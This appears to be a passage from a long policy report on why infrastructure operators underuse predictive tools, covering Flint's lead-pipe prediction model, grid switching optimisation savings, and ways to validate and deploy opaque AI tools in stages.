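All five precincts were among those the model ranked least likely to have lead. In the five it ranked most likely, with predicted rates of 84% to 93%, crews dug only 74 times all year and found hazardous pipes almost every time. They did not dig at all in two of those precincts.

The table also shows that the model overestimated how much lead the safer neighbourhoods had. Its predictions imply about 300 hazardous pipes in the five most-dug precincts, but crews found about 130. The model still ranked neighbourhoods well, which is what matters for deciding where to dig next.

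The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, was already in court with the city over a settlement that required Flint to replace its hazardous pipes. NRDC argued that the city was digging in the wrong places, and the state said it would suspend payments for the work. In February 2019 the city agreed to use the model again. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the agreement required crews to finish a list of up to 5,200 addresses with the highest probabilities before digging almost anywhere else, and required the city to report its progress every month. A federal court approved the change in March.

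### Why the published hit rates differ

Published hit rates for 2017 range from 70% to more than 80%. The lower figure covers every home that crews checked, including hydrovac inspections at homes where the researchers were unsure. The higher one covers only the homes that crews visited intending to replace a pipe, as Schwartz explained in Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*. In Abernethy and colleagues' data, 68% of all the homes checked by the end of September 2017 had needed a new pipe, compared with 81% of those that crews visited to replace one.

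For 2018, most sources give a rate of 15%. BigDATAwire's *How Data Science Is Fighting the Flint Water Crisis* (2020) gives 10–12%, but for the period just after the city stopped using the model. Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019) gives 21%, from an analysis for the court that probably covered only part of the year. The fairest comparison is between 70% and 15%, because both rates count every property checked in a year, while comparing 80% with 15% exaggerates the fall.

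The 2019 results are better evidence for the model because they compare homes checked in the same year. Crews found hazardous pipes at 64% of the homes the model rated likely to have them and 3% of the others, according to *MLive*, a BlueConduit post that quotes the local news outlet of the same name. Crews checked 3,863 homes in all and replaced 1,413 pipes, which implies that the model had rated a little over half of the checked homes likely to have hazardous pipes.

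### What a low hit rate costs

Webb and colleagues turn hit rates into money with a simple formula. Contractors in Flint received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found only copper. If a share r of digs finds a hazardous pipe, finding N of them takes N/r digs, and N/r − N of those digs find copper. The total cost in dollars is therefore

C = 5,000N + 3,000N(1/r − 1)

At a hit rate of 70%, replacing 100 pipes takes about 143 digs, of which 43 find copper. The work costs about $629,000, or $6,300 per replacement. At 15%, the same 100 replacements take 667 digs, of which 567 find copper, and each replacement costs $22,000.

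Improving the hit rate saves the most money when the rate is low. Raising it from 15% to 30% saves $10,000 per replacement, while raising it from 70% to 85% saves less than $800. Even a mediocre model can therefore save more for a city with a very poor method than an excellent model would for a city that already chooses well.

Even choosing homes at random would have worked better than Flint's approach in 2018. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports the final count of about 31,930 addresses excavated by the end of July 2026. Crews replaced lead lines at 11,600, cut off lead lines at 1,380 and found copper at 18,950. Subtracting the 2017 results leaves about 23,100 addresses, roughly 29% of which had hazardous pipes. If crews had picked from these addresses at random, they would have found lead about twice as often as they did in 2018, at a cost of around $12,300 per replacement.

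The model could not have kept up a 70% hit rate over all 10,531 digs in 2018, because only about 6,750 hazardous pipes remained. But if crews had made half as many digs at the 64% rate they achieved in 2019, they would have found about 3,370 hazardous pipes, more than twice as many as they found in 2018.

### How much Flint really lost

Digging up copper pipes in 2018 cost almost $27 million by the formula. Some of those checks used the cheaper hydrovac, so the true figure was probably lower. Water Online puts it at $19.4 million. Not all of this counts as forgone benefit.

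Most of that money would have been spent anyway. The settlement already covered far more homes than the model rated likely, and the city went on to check nearly every address. Using the model in 2018 would only have postponed most of the copper digs. At $3,000 each, the 18,950 copper addresses would cost about $57 million to dig in any order. BlueConduit, the company that grew out of the project, claims in a marketing article, *How Artificial Intelligence Improves Efforts to Find and Replace Lead Service Lines*, that Flint saved "tens of millions of dollars in unneeded excavations", which is hard to reconcile with the final count.

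Flint mainly lost time. On the estimate above, about 1,800 more homes would have had their lead pipes replaced in 2018 instead of a year or more later. Waiting was less dangerous than it had been in 2015. The settlement provided water filters and, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026), a release from Michigan's environment department (EGLE), the city's water has met the federal standard for lead since July 2016. But a city meets that standard if nine-tenths of its samples are low enough, so some homes could still have had high levels.

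The order of digging also mattered because the money could have run out. The state had promised up to $97 million, and the city had spent about $67 million of it by March 2019, according to NRDC's *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019). If the funding had ended early, a city that had dug first at the homes most likely to have lead pipes would have left mostly copper pipes in the ground.

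The later delays had little to do with the model. Crews did not remove the last known lead pipe in use until July 2026, seven years after the model was back in use. NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* describes missed deadlines, unrepaired pavements, and a 2024 ruling that the city was in contempt of court.

### Testing the case for the model

The people who published the comparison had built the model and later founded BlueConduit to sell it. That is a reason for caution, although their 2018 figures come from excavation records that the lawsuit had made public. A stronger reason is that they compared 2018 with years when crews worked in the areas with the most lead. Any method would have found less as crews moved into newer neighbourhoods. The precinct results and the gap between 64% and 3% in 2019 are more convincing, because a general shortage of lead can't explain either.

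A hit rate also doesn't measure the value of finding copper. A family that learns its pipe is safe can stop worrying, and residents whose government had already misled them about their water had little reason to accept a probability instead. For homes that the model rated unlikely to have hazardous pipes, where the hit rate was 3%, the formula gives a cost of about $102,000 per hazardous pipe removed. For that price the city also gives about 32 other households a definite answer. Whether that is worth the money is a political question that the model can't settle, and Schwartz himself supported checking every line.

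When crews dig up whole blocks, they also spend less time moving between sites, and nobody has to watch a neighbour get a new pipe while their own stays in the ground. But this lowers the share of digs that find hazardous pipes, even in areas where those pipes are common. A May 2018 map in a BlueConduit presentation (2022) shows homes with a 91% chance of a hazardous pipe next to or across the street from homes with a 12% or 14% chance.

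None of this justifies leaving the worst precincts until last. The city could have planned to check every home and still started with those most likely to have hazardous pipes. It could even have worked in every ward at once, starting with the highest-risk blocks in each. Between January and August 2018, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found 46 hazardous pipes. In the Fifth Ward, they dug at 163 homes and found 156. Checking every home was reasonable, but the city underused the tool by ignoring its ranking, since following it would have cost little and removed most of the lead sooner.

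A federal judge drew the same distinction in 2020, when the city wanted to skip 180 homes in two newer neighbourhoods because it believed they had copper pipes. The model predicted hazardous pipes at 48 of them, and crews had found such pipes at three of the eight homes checked there. The judge ruled that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority" and did not excuse the city from digging (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement*, 2020).

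### Distrust or politics

AECOM did express distrust of the model. According to the news site Bridge Michigan, Wong swore in a court statement that he was "not aware" of any algorithm that could reliably predict what old buried pipes were made of. He added that developing a model could cost up to $350,000 in consulting fees. By then the model had two years of results, and its developers were offering it for free. An appendix to Wong's statement even included a map based on the model's predictions. He could have checked those predictions against his crews' results, so this refusal is hard to defend.

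But the most damaging policies came partly from the mayor, who asked for work in every ward and later for digging at every house. Her reasons were that people complained when crews worked on a neighbour's house but not theirs, and that a full excavation gave "a 100 percent guarantee". Weaver later said that residents distrusted the government more than the model. Wong told The Atlantic that the city would have had to tell people to trust a computer model, and that "the citizens are just not going to trust that".

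Politics therefore seems to explain more of the loss than the engineers' distrust, and the poor handover made both worse. Nobody can divide the fall from 70% to 15% precisely among these causes. The model returned because of a lawsuit rather than new test results, which suggests that accuracy was not the main issue. Better validation might have answered Wong's doubts, but it would not have explained to a councillor why crews were working in someone else's ward.

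### What better switching could save on the grid

In electricity, the clearest estimates of forgone benefit concern network switching, the changing of substation connections to relieve overloaded lines. Engineers call choosing these changes by software topology optimisation. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) studied it in 2025. Its engineers still find useful changes by hand, relying on experience. NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025) and Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization*, a guide from a US government laboratory, give these savings:

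| Where | Saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £75 million a year | Projection from tests in 2020–21 |
| Britain | £425,000 | One switching plan found in those tests |
| MISO, mainly the US Midwest | $100 million | Reported as achieved, period not given |
| PJM, mainly the eastern US | Over $100 million a year | Unclear whether measured or modelled |
| SPP, central US | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Unclear whether measured or modelled |
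| European university research | Up to 50% of the cost of relieving overloads | Modelled |

NESO's £75 million saving is a projection. Engineers can work out the effect of one or two planned switching changes by hand, but considering two or three together becomes too complex. NESO estimates that software able to do this would save another 1–3% of what it spends on balancing the grid. If £75 million is the top of that range, the bottom is £25 million. Reaching £75 million would take about 176 plans a year as good as the one that saved £425,000, or roughly one every two days.

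Unlike many advertised savings, this estimate accounts for what engineers already do by hand, but it leaves out the cost of the tool. NESO expects full automation to cost £50–100 million over several years. Excluding running costs, savings would cover £100 million in 16 months at £75 million a year, or in four years at £25 million a year. Full automation might also save more than projected, because the projection covers only simple combinations of changes.

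Operators could not, for example, achieve the 50% saving advertised in university research. According to NESO, it requires long computations and many simultaneous switching changes, which makes it impractical in a control room.

Distrust does little to explain why Britain isn't saving the £75 million, because the tool that would save it does not yet exist. NESO interviewed nine grid operators and six suppliers and found no product that deals with overloads, voltage and stability together. Existing tools have displays poorly suited to control rooms and don't connect properly to the systems operators already have. NESO aims to have a basic version, which would handle only overloads, by March 2028. Its control-room operators may still distrust the tool once they have it.

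The American guide, by contrast, gives the technology the highest possible score for readiness, probably because the two organisations are judging different products. American companies already use software that suggests ways to relieve overloads, while NESO wants a tool that also covers voltage and stability and fits into its control room.

The American figures have other limitations. The $100 million at MISO is a benefit from using a tool, so it is only a rough guide to what a similar grid without one might be missing. The PJM and SPP figures are savings in congestion costs, the extra that customers pay when overloaded lines keep out cheaper power. Part of these savings would otherwise have gone to power stations, so society as a whole gains less than customers do.

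In its guide, Idaho National Laboratory mainly blames incentives, including rules that reward capital spending, for American companies not using these tools when they could. Switching has an additional problem. Traders and suppliers hold financial contracts that pay out according to congestion between two places, and the markets issue these contracts on the assumption that the network's connections stay the same. Switching changes those connections, which can leave too little money to pay the contract holders and so give them a reason to object. The guide doesn't attribute any of the unused savings to distrust.

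Most of this does not depend on AI in the sense of machine learning. NESO found that the tools mostly use conventional mathematical optimisation, and that only a handful of grid operators have started adding machine learning. The estimates therefore show the value of better software for choosing switching actions. Machine learning might make the search faster, but neither source estimates how much that alone would save.

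Estimates for the whole energy sector, such as those from the International Energy Agency, are even worse measures of the benefit lost when tools go unused. They are modelled projections of what AI could do if companies adopted it widely. The loss from distrust could be small even if the potential saving is large, because calculating it would mean subtracting the savings from tools that companies would adopt anyway, the savings that conventional software could achieve, the cost of adoption, and the savings lost when tools go unused for other reasons.

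### Who bears the loss

The people who decide against a tool rarely bear the losses. In Flint, state and federal taxpayers paid contractors $3,000 for each copper pipe they dug up, and AECOM's contract was renewed for another $1.1 million, while households with lead pipes waited longer to have them replaced. In electricity, Idaho National Laboratory notes that savings from better switching go mainly to customers, while the companies that own the lines would have to pay for the software.

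People are less likely to fight a loss that is spread widely. In Flint, several thousand households had a serious grievance, and groups acting for them could show a judge how many holes had been dug without finding lead pipe. Britain has about 28 million households, so even if they bore the whole £75 million, each would lose less than £3 a year. No customer would sue over that, and electricity bills don't show which switching options the control room never considered.

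## Validation as a substitute for inspection

Operators who can't see how a tool works can still validate it, which means testing whether it performs well enough for a stated use under stated conditions. A demand forecast may be accurate enough for deciding when to charge batteries but too rough for deciding how many power stations to keep running, and a tool that works all summer may fail in an ice storm.

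### Testing on past data

Engineers usually start by training a tool on one part of a company's records and testing it on another. A large model can memorise its training data, so a high score on that data proves little.

How operators divide their records between training and testing matters. Suppose a water company records demand every 15 minutes and sets aside a random tenth of the readings for the test. For most test readings, the training data then includes the readings 15 minutes before and after, so the tool can score well by estimating a value between them. It won't have the later reading when it forecasts tomorrow's demand. Training on data from 2021 to 2024 and testing on data from 2025 is much closer to real use.

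Comparing many tools also inflates the winner's score. Suppose 20 suppliers offer tools that are each correct 90% of the time, and a grid company tests them all on the same 200 past cases (these numbers and those in the examples below are invented). The highest score will typically be about 94%, purely by luck. The company would have to test the winning tool again on new cases to find out that it is no better than the others.

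Past cases may also be unrepresentative. A model that always predicted lead would have been right 96% of the time on the homes that Flint's officials picked for most of the early digs.

Tools that recommend actions are harder to test this way because the records show only the results of what operators did. If an operator paid a power station to reduce its output and the tool would have opened a circuit breaker instead, engineers need a simulator to find out what opening the breaker would have done.

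### Replaying emergencies in a simulator

To replay an emergency, engineers load the state of the grid just before it began, let the tool respond, and calculate the power on every line. They can also make the emergency worse, for example by removing another line, which would be too dangerous to try on a real grid.

These tests can miss whatever the simulator leaves out. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (2021), a report for the US Department of Energy by Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, explains that control rooms use a network model that includes the switches inside substations, while planning engineers use a simpler one without them. It describes a European substation where a switch joining its two halves opened. Several lines overloaded, and the grid split in two within 20 seconds. Planning studies had overlooked this kind of failure because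 their model had no such switch. A tool could pass every test on the simpler model without being tested on this kind of failure.

Engineers also can't test a tool on an emergency that nobody has imagined. They can create a thousand variations of one historic storm, but these give much less evidence than a thousand different storms would, because a tool that copes with one variation will probably cope with most of the others.

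### Stating the conditions for use

Once the tests are done, engineers can write down the conditions in which the results apply, which railway engineers call the operational design domain. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom give the example of a tool that looks for faulty welds in photographs. Experts specified how bright the image must be, and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. For a tool that recommends switching on a grid, the conditions might cover total demand, wind speed and the number of lines out of service. Conventional software can check these conditions before every recommendation and withhold the tool's advice if any is not met.

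Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a safety standard that emphasises defining these conditions, detecting when a system has left them, and switching to a safe fallback. Defining the conditions is difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for giving developers only limited guidance on how to do it.

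Conditions can also change slowly. Statistical tests can detect data drift by raising an alarm when recent readings differ too much from the training data. But the readings can stay within their usual range while their relationship to demand changes. If thousands of households install electric heating, demand at 2°C will be higher than it used to be, although 2°C is still an ordinary temperature. The company will notice only if it keeps comparing forecasts with actual demand.

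A drift alarm can itself cause underuse. If it gives a false alarm in 1% of hours, operators lose the tool about 88 times a year. Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that operators may turn off a tool that produces false alarms.

### Checking the tool's confidence

Many tools state how confident they are in each recommendation. To check this, engineers group past recommendations by stated confidence and count how many were right:

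| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% |

This tool's stated confidence is accurate in the top group but 10 points too high in the middle group, where it states 80% and is right 70% of the time. If mistakes are serious enough that a recommendation is worth following only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right, an operator who believed the stated 80% would follow the middle group's recommendations when they shouldn't.

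A tool's confidence scores can be accurate without helping operators tell its good advice from its bad. For example, a tool that was right 80% of the time could report 80% confidence in every recommendation.

The company should also make a separate table for the cases where the tool and the operator disagreed, because following the tool changes nothing when they agree. Suppose they disagreed on 30 of the 500 recommendations in the top group, and the tool was right in 12 of those. An operator who saw "95%" during a disagreement would be wrong to defer to the tool, because it was right in only 40% of those cases.

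### Independent audit

Suppliers have an incentive to choose tests their tools will pass, and many buyers lack the staff to design their own. An independent auditor can test the tool on cases the supplier has never seen and report the failures as well as the average score. The supplier doesn't have to reveal how the tool works. The NATS exam for air traffic control agents worked similarly.

The auditor has to keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, because a supplier that knows them can adjust its tool to pass them. The auditor is also less independent if the supplier chooses and pays it, since it may lose business by failing the supplier's tools. Customers might do better to choose an auditor together and share the cost.

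### What a clean record proves

Even a perfect test result leaves room for failures. Suppose a tool has a probability f of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of f at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

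The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A tool that makes one recommendation an hour makes 8,760 in a year. If none of them fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/8,760, or about 1 in 2,900. At that rate, the tool would fail about three times in the next year. It may well be much better than that, but one year without failures isn't enough to show it. If the tool fails once during the year, the bound rises to about 4.7/8,760, or nearly five failures a year.

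Three failures a year might be acceptable for a demand forecast but not for a tool that can disconnect a hospital. Railways set limits for such dangerous failures using four safety integrity levels. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues mention an analysis of the Copenhagen Metro that put control of the train doors at level 3 and the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, at level 4. Applying the 3/n rule to the limits they list shows how long a tool would have to run without a dangerous failure to meet each level by testing alone:

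| Level | Maximum rate of dangerous failures | Clean running needed, one installation | Clean running needed, 1,000 installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 13 days |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years | 4 months |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years | 34 years |

Engineers don't test ordinary signalling software for 34,000 years either. They supplement testing with design rules, analysis and sometimes mathematical proof, most of which require them to read the code. This is a strong argument for inspection, because people who can't read a tool have to rely mainly on testing, which can't show that failures are rare enough for the most dangerous jobs.

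According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the target accuracy for AI models is typically 80% to 99%. A model that made one decision an hour and was right 99% of the time would make a mistake every 100 hours, a thousand times as often as level 1 allows. This comparison overstates the risk if other equipment catches most mistakes before they become dangerous.

### Storms, new equipment and retraining

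The 3/n rule assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. Suppose 20 of the year's 8,760 hours fell during severe storms. For storms alone, n is only 20 and the exact upper bound is about 14%, slightly below the 15% that 3/n gives. If the 20 hours came from just two storms, and a tool that works in one hour of a storm nearly always works in the next, then the effective n is closer to 2 and the exact bound is about 78%. A year without failures is therefore almost no evidence that the tool will work in a storm.

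New equipment also makes the tool's earlier record a weaker guide to how it will perform, because connecting a large data centre or a new power line to the grid changes how power flows.

Retraining in effect produces a new tool. If a supplier retrains its model every month, each version makes only about 730 recommendations before the next one replaces it. A month without failures can't rule out a rate of three failures a month, or 36 a year. The company can recover some of the lost evidence by running each new version on stored cases, including every case that an earlier version got wrong.

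The company can do this only if it knows the model has changed. The security standard CIP-010 requires North American grid companies to keep a record of the software on important systems and control changes to it. But *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a post by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier can update a model and change how a tool behaves without changing anything in that record. A contract could require the supplier to announce every update and let the customer test it first.

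### Checking each action against physical limits

A company can also limit the harm a failure causes. Before anyone carries out an AI model's recommendation to open a circuit breaker, conventional software can calculate how much power each line would carry, and how much it would carry if another line failed. If any line would exceed its limit, the software blocks the action and the operator follows the usual procedure. Engineers can read and test this software even if nobody can read the AI model, and control rooms already have programs that make such calculations.

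With a check like this, a bad recommendation does harm only if the check misses it. Suppose the tool makes three dangerous recommendations a year, the highest rate still plausible after a year with none, and the check misses one in a hundred. A dangerous action would then get through about once every 33 years.

That calculation assumes the tool and the check fail for different reasons. If both use the same sensors, one false reading can mislead both. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous recommendations come from false readings and the check misses all of them. A dangerous action would then get through about once in three years. Making the check ten times better at catching the other mistakes would hardly lower that rate, but adding a second source of readings could lower it a lot.

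Checks of this kind have other limits. They block dangerous actions but not needlessly expensive ones, and they can't help when the tool fails to recommend something urgent. Blocking an action can also be unsafe if a line is already overheating. The checks don't work for forecasts, because operators can't use physical laws to show today that tomorrow's demand forecast is wrong. A grid company can instead limit the harm from a bad forecast by keeping spare generation ready.

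### What formal proof can cover

Formal proof can make the checking program itself much more reliable. Engineers write a precise statement of what the program must or must not do and prove mathematically that it holds for every input it covers, not just the ones they have tested. A computer checks each step of the proof.

A formal proof can show, for example, that a program won't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Proofs like this have taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

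A grid company could use similar methods on the ordinary code around an AI model. Engineers might prove that the checking program never approves an action when it calculates that a line would exceed its limit. The proof would not show that the sensors are accurate or that someone entered the right limit for each line.

Engineers can prove some narrow facts about a forecasting model, but not that its forecasts are right, because that depends on the weather and on what millions of people do tomorrow. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe methods that guarantee a model's output won't change if its input changes by less than a certain amount. For models that output a number, other methods limit how much that number can change. For example, if engineers prove that a forecast moves by at most 2 MW for every 1 MW of error in a demand reading, a 5 MW sensor error can shift the forecast by no more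 than 10 MW. This protects against small sensor errors and some kinds of tampering, but a stable forecast can still be wrong.

Few developers of AI agents seem to use these methods so far. Al-Refai and colleagues found limited use of formal proof and live monitoring in all four engineering fields they surveyed. If proofs become easier to produce, their use may grow sooner for the code around the models than for the models themselves.

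### What official bodies ask for

EASA comes closest to accepting validation in place of inspection. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions, including in abnormal situations and edge cases, and for monitoring after it enters service. It also wants users to understand the system's purpose and limits, but the amount of explanation depends on the situation.

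Under EASA's approach, a tool may not need approval if people or other systems fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on an unverified output for safety, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk. A good checking program could therefore spare a company much of the work of validating an opaque model. Most of this is still a proposal. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and in June 2026 it published draft guidance that covers systems operating with no person present.

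Some pilots want stricter rules. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such applications if nobody can understand or track their decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Railways are stricter too. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. They think the only explanation anyone can safely trust comes from a model simple enough to understand, such as a short set of rules. Their view is sound for functions at level 4, where testing alone would take thousands of years, but much less convincing when a conventional program can check every recommendation a tool makes.

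The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for infrastructure to safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists roads, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway", because a system must meet several conditions to count as high-risk.

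The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It postponed the high-risk rules for infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. It also excludes from these rules AI used solely to improve performance or efficiency, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. A tool that recommends cheaper switching may or may not be excluded, because its purpose is to save money but a bad recommendation could black out a hospital. If a separate program blocks every dangerous action, the supplier has a better case that the tool is not a safety component.

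Suppliers of high-risk infrastructure tools will mostly assess their own products. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessors. Tools on the market before the rules take effect don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. This spares suppliers from recertifying old products, but it may discourage them from making major improvements.

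CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners gave more general guidance in December 2025. They advised operators to test AI systems continuously, keep people in charge of safety, and make sure that equipment can fall back to a safe state, but they didn't set a minimum accuracy or number of trials.

North American grid rules regulate the use of a tool more than its accuracy. Grid companies must assess their network at least every 30 minutes. Cassiadoro and colleagues explain that a tool used for these assessments becomes subject to mandatory reliability and security standards. The company needs staff to support the tool day and night, and may have to report itself if the tool is out of service for more than 30 minutes. These duties make sense for a tool that operators depend on, but they add to its cost, and a company may avoid them by never giving a useful tool an official role.

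| Source of guidance or rules | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Mostly proposals | Evidence of performance within declared conditions |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary guidance | Testing, human oversight and a safe fallback |
| EU AI Act | Law, with infrastructure rules applying from December 2027 | Accuracy, robustness and transparency for safety components |
| North American grid standards | Mandatory, but not designed for AI | Availability, security and control of software changes |
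| Railway safety standards | In use, but not designed for AI | A maximum rate of dangerous failures |

### Whether validation changes what operators do

Passing these tests may allow a company to use a tool without making anyone want to use it. Flint's engineering contractor ignored a model that had two years of results. Cassiadoro and colleagues, drawing on decades of control-room experience, list six things a tool needs before staff will accept it, including accuracy. The tool must also address a real problem, resolve it efficiently, present a clear message, be available at all hours, and let operators take over if it fails. Engineers' usual validation methods cover accuracy well but cover the other five requirements poorly.

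Experiments have had mixed results when they showed people evidence of a tool's performance before asking them to decide whether to rely on it. Feedback made the students looking for hidden soldiers more willing to rely on the detector, but Dietvorst's participants became less willing to use a model after seeing its forecasts. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who knew how accurate the AI system was still followed it too rarely.

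None of these experiments involved infrastructure operators, who might respond differently. British air traffic controllers, for example, trust colleagues who have passed their exams, and might also trust a tool that had passed a similar one. Nobody seems to have tested this. Grid operators might also care more about a tool's record on their own network than about its average performance elsewhere.

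Researchers could test whether seeing a tool's record helps operators use it well. They could give two groups of control-room operators the same tool in a simulator, and show only one group its record on their network, including its worst mistakes. They would count how often each group followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of good recommendations that operators follow would take nearly 400 independent decisions per group, and more in practice because one operator's decisions tend to resemble each other. With 20 operators in each group, each operator would need to make at least 20 decisions, which might fit into a few days of the simulator training that many operators already do.

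## Staged deployment from silent trial to automatic control

A company can test a tool for years without learning whether its staff would use it. In a staged deployment, the company gathers evidence about both the tool and its users. It first runs the tool silently, then lets the tool advise, then lets it act within narrow limits, and widens those limits only while the results stay good.

### Why an unused tool stays unused

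Operators judge a tool largely by its results, but an unused tool produces none. Those who doubt it at first don't use it, so they see nothing that could change their minds and stay doubtful.

A beta distribution shows how much evidence people with different starting opinions need. It treats an opinion about a tool's success rate as if the person had already seen some successes and failures. Someone who starts with a successes and b failures in mind, and then sees s successes and f failures, should expect the tool to succeed next time with probability

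(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neutral operator starts as if they had seen the tool succeed once and fail once, and so expects it to work half the time. A sceptical operator starts as if they had seen 4 successes and 6 failures, and so expects it to work 40% of the time. Each will rely on the tool once they expect it to work 90% of the time. The neutral operator needs to see 8 successes in a row, which brings the tally to 9 successes in 10 trials. The sceptical operator needs to see 50, which brings the tally to 54 in 60.

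The sceptic starts only ten percentage points lower but needs six times as many successes, mainly because they hold their opinion more firmly. Another operator who started with 5 successes and 5 failures would also expect 50%, but would need 40 successes. For all of them, each failure adds nine to the number of successes needed.

Even a tool that works 95% of the time has only about an 8% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. With such a tool, the neutral operator typically needs about 16 uses to expect it to work 90% of the time, and the sceptic needs about 100. At two uses a month, that takes the neutral operator eight months and the sceptic more than four years. But if they won't use the tool until they expect 90%, neither ever starts. Both need evidence that someone can collect before they rely on the tool.

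Two people who expect the same success rate can also differ greatly in how certain they are. After 8 successes, the neutral operator should still put the chance that the tool's true success rate is below 80% at 13%, while the sceptic should put it at about 1% after 50 successes. If failures would be serious, 8 successes are far too few. Like the 3/n rule, this calculation assumes that future uses will resemble past ones.

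### Shadow running

In shadow running, the tool reads live data and records what it would have done while operators work as usual, so it has a track record before anyone has to rely on it. Engineers also find faults that tests on past data tend to miss, such as sensor readings that arrive late or answers that come after the operator has had to decide.

Forecasts are easy to check this way because a forecast of tomorrow's wind doesn't change the wind. Recommended actions are much harder to check because live data, like past records, show only the results of what operators did. Engineers can simulate the action the tool recommended, but they can't observe how the real grid would have responded to it, or how power companies would have changed their prices once they noticed the new pattern.

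Shadow running can also hide errors that build up. Suppose a tool for scheduling water pumps proposes pumping too little every hour, by 2% of the tank's capacity. During the trial, operators keep the tank at its usual level, so each hourly proposal looks almost right. If the tool were in charge and did not correct itself, the water level would be 24 percentage points too low after 12 hours, perhaps at a level where nobody had tested the tool.

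To decide whether a tool passes, the company should concentrate on cases where the tool's proposal differs from the operator's. Experienced operators can judge those cases with a simulator, without knowing which proposal came from the tool. The tool should pass if the judges prefer its proposals often enough to satisfy the decision rule, if its answers arrive in time, and if the independent safety check blocks every dangerous proposal. A forecasting tool should pass if its errors are smaller than those of the current method, including in the conditions where errors matter most.

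The company should set these tests and the length of the trial before the trial starts. Otherwise supporters can stop it after a good month, and opponents can always ask for another month.

### Advisory mode

In advisory mode, operators see the tool's proposals and decide what to do. The company learns whether they open the tool and understand it, and how the network responds to the proposals they accept. It still can't observe how the network would have responded to the proposals they reject.

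This can make a tool look better than it is. In an invented example, operators accept 400 of 1,000 proposals and 392 of those work, a success rate of 98%. They probably accepted the ones that looked safest. If only 80% of the other 600 would have worked, the tool's overall success rate is about 87%. A supplier who quoted the 98% as a reason to make the tool automatic would be overstating its success rate, because an automatic tool would carry out all 1,000 proposals.

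In advisory mode, operators also have to check the tool's advice while still doing the work themselves. If they are busy, they may stop opening the tool or accept its proposals without checking them. The company should therefore count unopened proposals separately from those that someone read and rejected, because only the latter are evidence of the advice's quality.

To pass this stage, a tool should produce good results when operators follow its advice, and operators should be able to recognise its mistakes. Real mistakes may be too rare to test this ability, so trainers can plant mistakes in a simulator. If operators rarely use the tool, the company should find out why before deciding whether the tool passes.

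### Supervised automatic control and wider limits

Once a tool acts by itself, its actions change the data it reads next, so the company sees for the first time whether small errors build up. The company also sees whether people can take over. A supervisor who has had nothing to do for weeks may notice a fault late or have lost some of the skill needed to deal with it.

A tool should pass this stage if it stays within its limits, staff take over quickly enough in unannounced drills, and results are better than under the old method. Results are easier to compare fairly than in advisory mode because the company can choose at random which days it puts the tool in control and which days it uses the old method. Over enough days, differences in weather and demand should roughly cancel out.

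Good results within narrow limits are weak evidence about wider ones. If a cooling tool has kept water between 7°C and 9°C for a year, nobody knows how well it would do at 12°C. The company should widen one limit at a time and treat each change as a new trial.

A staged deployment also needs a rule for taking authority away from the tool. Suppose a good tool makes a minor mistake in 1% of its decisions and a bad tool in 5% (the numbers are invented). If the company withdraws authority after a single mistake in 100 decisions, the good tool will lose it 63% of the time. If the company waits for three mistakes, the good tool will lose it 8% of the time and the bad one 88% of the time. The second rule is much better when mistakes do little harm, but a single mistake that could have blacked out a city should be enough to withdraw authority.

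### How the stages match the aviation agency's levels

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has a scale of AI authority that roughly fits these stages. The descriptions in the last column follow a 2026 EASA summary.

| Stage | Closest level | What the level means |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
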